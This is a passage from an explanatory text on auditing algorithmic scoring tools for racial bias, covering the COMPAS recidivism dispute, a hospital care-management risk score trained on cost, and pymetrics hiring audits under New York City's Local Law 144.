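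The journalists also wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. They had calculated that a higher score multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for black defendants. But white defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 compared with 1.06 for black defendants. Multiplying gives odds of about 1.45 for white defendants and 1.70 for black defendants, which correspond to the reoffending rates of 59% and 63% in the original analysis.

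A more basic mistake went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when the county assessed people. Anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up, so the journalists should have dropped them all, but they dropped only those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had. Without the 998, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

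The mistake hardly affects the journalists' main finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, so it does not change, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, which is the share of people with higher scores who reoffended, falls. If the overall false negative rate stays at 37%, the corrected counts imply a value of about 52% instead of 61%.

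### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. For any group of people and any cut-off,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.51, 510 reoffend and 490 do not. With a false negative rate of 0.35, 65% of the reoffenders, about 332 people, have higher scores. With a positive predictive value of 0.6, they make up 60% of everyone with a higher score, so the other 40% are about 221 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 221 out of 490, or about 45%.

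Now take a second group with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but a base rate of 0.39. The two calculations are

0.51/0.49 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.45

0.39/0.61 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.28

A higher score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders, yet non-reoffenders in the first group are much more likely to receive one. This example uses the reoffending rates of black and white defendants in the Broward data. The actual gap was wider, with higher scores for 45% of black non-reoffenders and 23% of white non-reoffenders, because COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

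A tool can satisfy predictive parity and have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups if the base rates are equal or if its predictions of reoffending are never wrong. Otherwise its designers have to give up at least one of these properties. They could keep predictive parity and lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, but Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then miss around 70% of black reoffenders. Or they could use a higher cut-off for black defendants, which would bring the error rates closer together but abandon predictive parity. She thinks giving up predictive parity may be preferable in some cases.

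Her reason is that unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when courts punish people for higher scores. If each person with a score of 5 or more spent 30 extra days in jail, then among people who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve an average of about 6.4 more days than white defendants (0.214 × 30), because their false positive rate is 21.4 percentage points higher. A defender of predictive parity can reply that separate cut-offs treat people with the same risk differently because of their race. A black defendant with a score of 5 might go home while a white defendant with the same score stayed in jail.

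This disagreement is about who should bear the harm from mistakes, so arithmetic can't settle it. COMPAS fails an audit that requires equal error rates. It comes close to passing one that requires predictive parity, although *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which applies a new statistical method to the same data, puts a 90% lower bound of 2.51% on the disparity. No law or standard specified which criterion the journalists should use. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) found that neither the audit nor the company's reply had resolved the factual dispute, but that the audit had alerted many people to the use of such tools in courts and prompted lawsuits and further research.

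### Reconstructing the formula

None of this shows how COMPAS arrives at a score. The company gave the journalists only the basics of its formula, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, including that it takes account of education and employment. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out the rest from the published scores. They started with an equation in Northpointe's guide for the violence score, which has roughly this form:

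raw score = −a × age − b × age at first arrest + c × history of violence + d × education and work + e × history of noncompliance

The letters a to e are weights that the company does not publish. Each of the last three factors is a subscale, a number that the software calculates from several questionnaire items. The software converts the raw score into a final score from 1 to 10. The general recidivism score has a similar form with different subscales.

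Only the two age terms can lower a score, so the lowest raw score at each age should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the least risky answer to every question. If the data include such a person at nearly every age, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age will show the effect of age alone. According to the guide's equation, this edge should be a straight line.

Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest COMPAS score at each age fell with age, but more slowly at older ages. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The decline in the violence score slowed more sharply, from 0.205 points a year below age 22 to 0.026 above 48.

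Age was the only input whose effect the researchers could estimate with any confidence. After subtracting the age curve from each score, they tried to predict the remainder from people's criminal records, and did so poorly. They had none of the 12 items on education and work or the 10 on drug and alcohol use, so those subscales may account for much of the remainder. They also could not check the age curve against the real formula. With black-box access, they could have tested it in minutes by entering the same defendant at different ages.

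### What the scores reveal about race

The curve casts doubt on the journalists' regression, which sorted people into three age bands. The middle band ran from 25 to 45, so the regression treated people of 26 and 44 as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, the 26-year-old's raw score would be about 0.8 points higher. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. Some of the effect that ProPublica attributed to race may therefore be due to age.

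Rudin and colleagues also added race to their own models of what remained of the COMPAS scores after subtracting the age curve. This barely improved the predictions. In the best model of the general score, the typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and called the journalists' analysis faulty.

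The criticism of the age bands is fair, but the bands probably don't explain the whole racial gap in scores. Chouldechova ran a similar regression on people who did not reoffend, using age in years instead of bands. The odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants before adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge. Her model assumed a straight-line effect of age, so it may also have attributed some of that effect to race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods designed to estimate causes and found racial bias of 12% to 19% in the COMPAS data. These methods can adjust only for what is in the data, which lack the answers about work, education and drugs.

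Comparing error rates doesn't require any assumption about age. But Rudin and colleagues showed that a fully transparent rule can produce gaps of the same kind. Their rule predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants, gaps roughly half the size of those for COMPAS. Unequal error rates alone therefore can't show that a formula uses race or a substitute for it. A critic could still object to the age rule because of whom it would keep in jail.

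### The company's response

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responded to the reconstruction. Rudin, Wang and Coker quoted and answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the equation in the guide was "clearly informal" and that the guide was no place to discuss how the model transforms its variables, which nearly confirms that the effect of age is not linear. They described the model as a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the loan model above. They also noted that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the scores and criminal history.

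The company also disputed how much information the scores use. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, stated that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agreed that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items.

On secrecy, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that "every agency using these instruments already has full access" to the variables and the scoring process, but this does not help the people being scored. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't prove that it had changed his score. Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward data with long criminal records and low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence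 score. They suspected data-entry errors, but only someone with the formula and the completed questionnaires could check.

Equivant has since developed a new version, called the COMPAS-R Core in its *Behind-the-Scenes*. The error rates and the age curve describe the scores that Broward County used in 2013 and 2014.

### Arrests as evidence of crime

Both sides in the dispute judged the scores against arrests, which are only a stand-in for offences because many offenders are never identified. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people the audit counted as false positives had probably committed new crimes without getting caught.

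The difference between reoffending and being arrested matters most if the chance of getting caught differs by race. Suppose 60% of both black and white defendants reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would show base rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in the Broward data, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. An auditor with only arrest records could not distinguish this from a real difference in reoffending. Geiger and colleagues report that critics of COMPAS asked how far the tool predicts what defendants will do, rather than whom police will arrest.

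The available evidence on arrests is less simple than that example. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that white offenders were generally arrested at higher rates for assault and robbery, mainly because police made arrests less often in places where a larger share of offenders were black. This difference between places is weak evidence of how police treat black and white suspects within one county, so it can't be used to correct the Broward figures. The study also found that arrest rates varied widely by type of crime, and warned that risk tools trained on arrests could severely underestimate reoffending by some groups, such as sex offenders.

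## A hospital risk score: auditing with the training target in view

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Each place in a programme is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide which patients to consider for one. The software gives each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

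Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the largest of these tools. They found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Unlike the auditors of COMPAS, they knew exactly what the model had learned to predict, so they could also explain the gap. They did not name the product, but the Star Tribune reported that it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group (*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019).

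### What the hospital's records contained

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They had the model's inputs, which came from insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but did not include race. They also had each patient's score for each year and knew the training target, which was the patient's total medical spending in the year ahead. Later claims showed what each patient's care had cost, and medical records showed diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.

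In health care, researchers often can't get either the proprietary algorithm or the sensitive records they would need to test it, the epidemiologist Milena Gianfrancesco said in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). In this case the hospital was a customer and already held the scores and the records, so the researchers didn't need the manufacturer's help. They had no contact with the company until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Nature reports that they found the problem by chance while studying the effects of the care programmes.

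The sample consisted of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Many appeared in more than one year, giving 11,929 yearly records for black patients and 88,080 for white patients. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and it prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

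### Equal costs and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration as their criterion, which is closely related to the predictive parity that Northpointe defended for COMPAS. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome:

E(Y | R, black) = E(Y | R, white)

The researchers could check this for two different outcomes, cost and health.

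| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but not for health. At the threshold for automatic identification, black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. A count of conditions does not reflect their severity, so the researchers also compared clinical measurements. Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher on average than white patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

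Both results can be true because black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than that of white patients with the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggested other causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data could not show how much each contributed.

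### An accurate forecast that understates need

Suppose two patients, Ruth and Denise, each have five chronic conditions. Ruth lives near the hospital and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $15,000 a year. Denise can't easily take time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Their spending last year followed the same pattern, and the model uses it to correctly predict $15,000 for Ruth and $12,000 for Denise.

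If the hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $14,000, Ruth gets one and Denise doesn't. Denise would need a sixth condition to qualify. This can happen even if the model has no data on race. If black patients are more often in Denise's position, they will have to be sicker to get a place.

A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no error. UnitedHealth defended the real product on these grounds, telling the Star Tribune that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Testing accuracy separately for each race would not have helped, since the score was about equally well calibrated for both. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) used data released with the study to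 show that making cost predictions fair does not remove unfairness in other measures of health.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. About 4.5% of black patients' records therefore qualified, compared with 2.8% of white patients'. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients.

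Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how the health gap affected selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but a better model is unlikely to reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict in advance.

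### Training on a different target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their training target. One predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest predictions accounted for, and how many of those patients were black.

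| Training target | Share of total costs (%) | Share of avoidable costs (%) | Share of chronic conditions (%) | Black patients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The racial composition of the selected group varied much more than accuracy did. The model trained on the health target selected almost twice as many black patients as the one trained on total costs. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures might have thought the choice of target was a minor technical matter.

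When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the training target to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and the researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, towards a version it could sell.

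New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. They told the company to either show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

### Whether doctors correct the score

Optum thanked the researchers but told Nature that their conclusion was "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many factors in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

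Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from the hospital's records that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

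These doctors could see the score, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the figures don't show whom doctors would choose on their own. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare algorithms with human decisions. His team's unpublished comparisons had found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than people.

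### The target or the inputs

A rival vendor soon reported that a score could predict cost without showing such a gap. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 black Medicare patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Among patients in the top 3% of scores in one of the two models tested, black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 21.7. Rode and Leida suggested that their models avoided the problem partly by not using past costs as inputs.

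Milliman was testing its own products, and it counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledged that a person who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that don't appear in any claim. If these unrecorded illnesses are more common among black patients, the test would miss part of the gap.

Their point about inputs has independent support, however. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available inputs and the other with only 128 measures of current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more black patients.

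More information made the selection worse because the target was only a stand-in for need. Let Y be the real aim, Y′ the training target, Z an extra input and X all the other inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, if the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

Among people who are alike in every other respect, those with a higher Z have higher values of the target but lower values of the real aim. In the main example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. By the same logic, if two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, the one who visits doctors more often probably has less undiscovered illness but will cost more.

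An auditor can calculate the covariance with the training target from ordinary records. The other covariance requires data on the real aim, which the COMPAS auditors lacked and this hospital had, at least approximately. The reanalysis used a synthetic copy of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) warn in *Access Denied* that synthetic data can lose outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities, so repeating the analysis on real records would give stronger evidence.

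The care programme can also distort the target. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found in the same synthetic data that cost was a wrong measure of illness at different rates for patients inside and outside the programme. Closer supervision may lead to more treatment, so enrolled patients may cost more than others who are equally ill.

### Newer scores

Developers still build models to predict cost, and a more accurate model can raise or lower black patients' scores. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) describes a model called Franklin that predicts costs much better than the existing HCC score. Franklin put 15.8% of black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under HCC, and 16.0% actually had costs in the lowest tenth. This is an improvement for setting payments to insurers, because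 the payer needs to know cost. But a hospital that used the same predictions to choose patients for extra care could give black patients lower priority than before.

The opposite happened in Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. According to *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a standard score underpredicted black patients' costs and overpredicted white patients' costs, by $11 to $46 a month. A more accurate model reduced these errors to between $5 and $25. An ordinary accuracy test split by race would have revealed the problem.

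Some hospitals now have better tools for such checks. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, measures several fairness criteria for each group and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are unacceptable. Its results still depend on the outcome the hospital chooses to measure.

Recorded diagnoses are not a perfect outcome either. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models that chose people for diabetes testing, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood tests. Among non-white participants whose blood test showed diabetes but who had no recorded diagnosis, the first model selected 32% and the second selected 89%. Much of this gain came from testing far more people. The second model selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetes.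 The blood test may also be less accurate for some groups, since HbA1c can be higher in black and South Asian people than in others with the same blood sugar.

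## Hiring software: audits by invitation and by law

Employers also buy software that scores people. In 2020 one seller, pymetrics, paid a team at Northeastern University to check its claim that its models did not favour any race or gender. Three years later New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, starting with hiring tools. Both kinds of audit rely on the four-fifths ratio, and a vendor can get a good result from either even if its software disadvantages black applicants for particular jobs.

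### How pymetrics chose applicants

Applicants to employers that used pymetrics played 12 online games, adapted from psychology experiments and meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The software turned each person's play into a list of numbers, 64 in the version the Northeastern team examined. For each job, pymetrics trained a separate model to distinguish the employer's high performers, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. It then recommended applicants who played like the high performers.

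The training target was therefore similarity to successful current staff. As with the hospital score, this target may not match what the user cares about, which here is how well an applicant would do the job.

The company claimed that every model had to pass a bias test before an employer could use it. Its data scientists ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and gender. They then applied the four-fifths rule to the groups' pass rates. If the model failed, they searched for a version that did better and released no model if they found none.

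### Terms and access

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call their work a cooperative audit because outsiders examined the system with the company's help. The contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, set the price at $104,465, paid to the university as a grant. The auditors had received all of it before they delivered their findings. pymetrics could read drafts 30 days before publication, ask for trade secrets to be removed, and have any repairs it made described in the report, but it could not edit the findings. Christo Wilson, who led the team, had to promise not to work for a competitor, and he explains in *Algorithm Audits* that access to the code depended on this promise.

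Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, they contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the methods or results. The university team of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues also wrote a report without them, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. At the company's request, the team redacted the section on model training in the public version.

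pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals, source code and eight "notebooks", the files in which its data scientists build and document a model. One notebook was blank. Six came from models in use: the company picked five at random and added one for a client that had asked for major changes to the bias test. The last came with all the data for one job, including players' race and gender, so the auditors could retrain that model themselves. In the terms used earlier, they had white-box access to one model, together with outside-the-box access to the process that produced the others.

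The company knew that the team would examine how it trained and tested models, but did not know the team's questions or tests in advance. The table lists the five questions.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the ratio correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender as an input? | Read the code and checked the training data | No, and they use no obvious stand-in such as a postcode |
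| Can bad data from an employer get a biased model past the test? | Fed the software manipulated data | No attempt succeeded |
| Can staff release a biased model? | Reviewed the company's procedures | The software does not stop them, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist's review make it unlikely |
| Does the way the company prepares data distort the test? | Filled in missing data by other methods and repeated the test | The ratio hardly changed |

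For the attacks, the auditors imagined a dishonest employer. It might supply data only from staff of a single race, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. Each time, the software either found a model that passed the test or refused to continue.

The auditors used their access to the records to check how the software handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that black players had different amounts of missing data from white and Asian players, and that groups also differed in how they played, so a single median could have suited some groups better than others. When the auditors filled the gaps using several more accurate methods, the model still passed the four-fifths test at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile of scores. An auditor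 who saw only the model's decisions could not have noticed the possible problem or ruled it out.

### What the pass did not cover

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to many exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness. They had also agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender, although *Gender Shades* had found the highest error rates for one such combination, darker-skinned women. They did not check models the company customised for particular clients, or its yearly tests on real applicants.

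They also did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters at work. Wilson stressed this omission to the trade publication HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). Other researchers have questioned whether how someone plays a game can predict job success at all.

A narrow scope is reasonable, since nobody can examine everything in one summer, but the result can mislead when people repeat it without the scope. The auditors showed that the standard code calculated the ratio correctly, and gave good reasons to believe that each standard model had passed on its bias group. An employer who hears that pymetrics "passed an independent bias audit" may assume things the audit did not establish, such as that the software will recommend the employer's own applicants at similar rates whatever their race, or even that it picks good workers.

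Suppose a model passes 50% of the white players in the bias group and 45% of the black players, a ratio of 0.90. The employer then advertises a warehouse job. The black applicants differ from the black players in the bias group, perhaps in age, and only 35% of them pass, compared with 50% of the white applicants. The ratio is now 0.70, even though the code works as the auditors described.

Wilson and colleagues knew about this weakness. The bias group consisted of people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had chosen to state their race, and the auditors could not directly check whether such people resembled future applicants. The company gave them an internal study of about 40,000 applicants, which suggested that willingness to state one's race did not differ much between groups, but they found this only partly reassuring. Yet they wrote in their report's summary that the process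 "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", without mentioning that this conformity was measured on the bias group.

### Four million real applications

pymetrics later gave other researchers the data to check what happened to real applicants, under an agreement that it could not edit or veto their work. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

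The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had also pooled all applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. But federal guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found that 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

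A small example shows how pooling can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Second job | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The 2020 audit covered only the tests the company ran before releasing a model, so these results don't contradict it, but they show how much depended on what the audit left out. The company said it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but gaps in some positions may have built up before such a test.

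The 2026 study also has limits. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers treated applicants as rejected if the software did not recommend them, although employers used the recommendations in different ways. A low ratio is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove that it broke the law. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

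The researchers also found that a person rejected by one model was more likely to be rejected by others, a problem that no comparison between groups would reveal. This happened because pymetrics stored each player's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

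### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers in the city from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

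Employers and employment agencies must commission the audits, even though most of them lease their tools from vendors. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that, as a result, usually neither the employer nor the auditor has access to the training data or the tool's inner workings.

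The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its own hiring process.

The central figure in the published summary is the impact ratio:

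impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The law requires auditors to calculate this ratio for each gender, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, which is more than the pymetrics audit covered. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, auditors compare scoring rates in the same way.

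A ratio of 0.67 is below four-fifths, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes this figure has met the audit requirement, even if it keeps using the tool. Federal discrimination law still applies, and a regulator or a rejected applicant could use the published figure as a reason to look further.

An auditor can calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet that lists each applicant's group and the tool's decision, without seeing the code, weights or training data, or querying the tool. The calculation is routine enough that an auditing firm has built software to do it, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.0 with enough applicants, although it would be useless to the employer and unfair to anyone well qualified. The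 ratio also doesn't show why a gap exists or how to reduce it.

The number of applicants matters too. If the tool had selected 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, and a result of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The result is 2.8 with 100 applicants of each gender and 0.9 with 10 of each.

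An auditor may choose to do more than this. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The official guidance also describes a vendor pooling data from several employers for one audit, and Bommasani and colleagues read its worked example as merging all the employers' data. Calculated that way, their own data would give black applicants a reassuring impact ratio of 0.90.

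Pymetrics has also been audited under the law. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) describes the auditor's task as giving an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing. Pymetrics was responsible for ensuring that its documents contained no misrepresentations. BABL AI noted that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms, and repeated this in a 2025 audit of a Harver tool.

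### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have put the report where the students didn't find it, or commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish the result. The city keeps no central register of audits that would help separate these cases. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

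Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. They are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a low ratio has good reason to keep it private. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal case or a private lawsuit could cost far more.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by DLA Piper, a law firm with an interest in the subject, the city's consumer protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints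 about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover the much larger number that had published nothing.

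The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised closer reviews and better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Job seekers rarely know that a tool has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

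### Rights of access in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger rights. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) report a concern that such large clients could use their market power to influence their auditors. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from platforms, but it does not cover hiring software as such. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk, but Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for giving outside researchers no similar access.

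### A first step or audit-washing

Supporters of minimal audits can point out that the alternative is often no audit. No law makes employers publish the bias of their human recruiters, so even a crude ratio gives applicants information about software that they don't have about recruiters. *Null Compliance* criticizes the New York law but credits it with creating a market for auditors, a place to try out methods, and some public information about tools employers use. Frida Polli of pymetrics said in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* that the law "could be a big moment" for responsible regulation, although her company had already passed an audit and stood to gain from a rule that others might find harder to meet.

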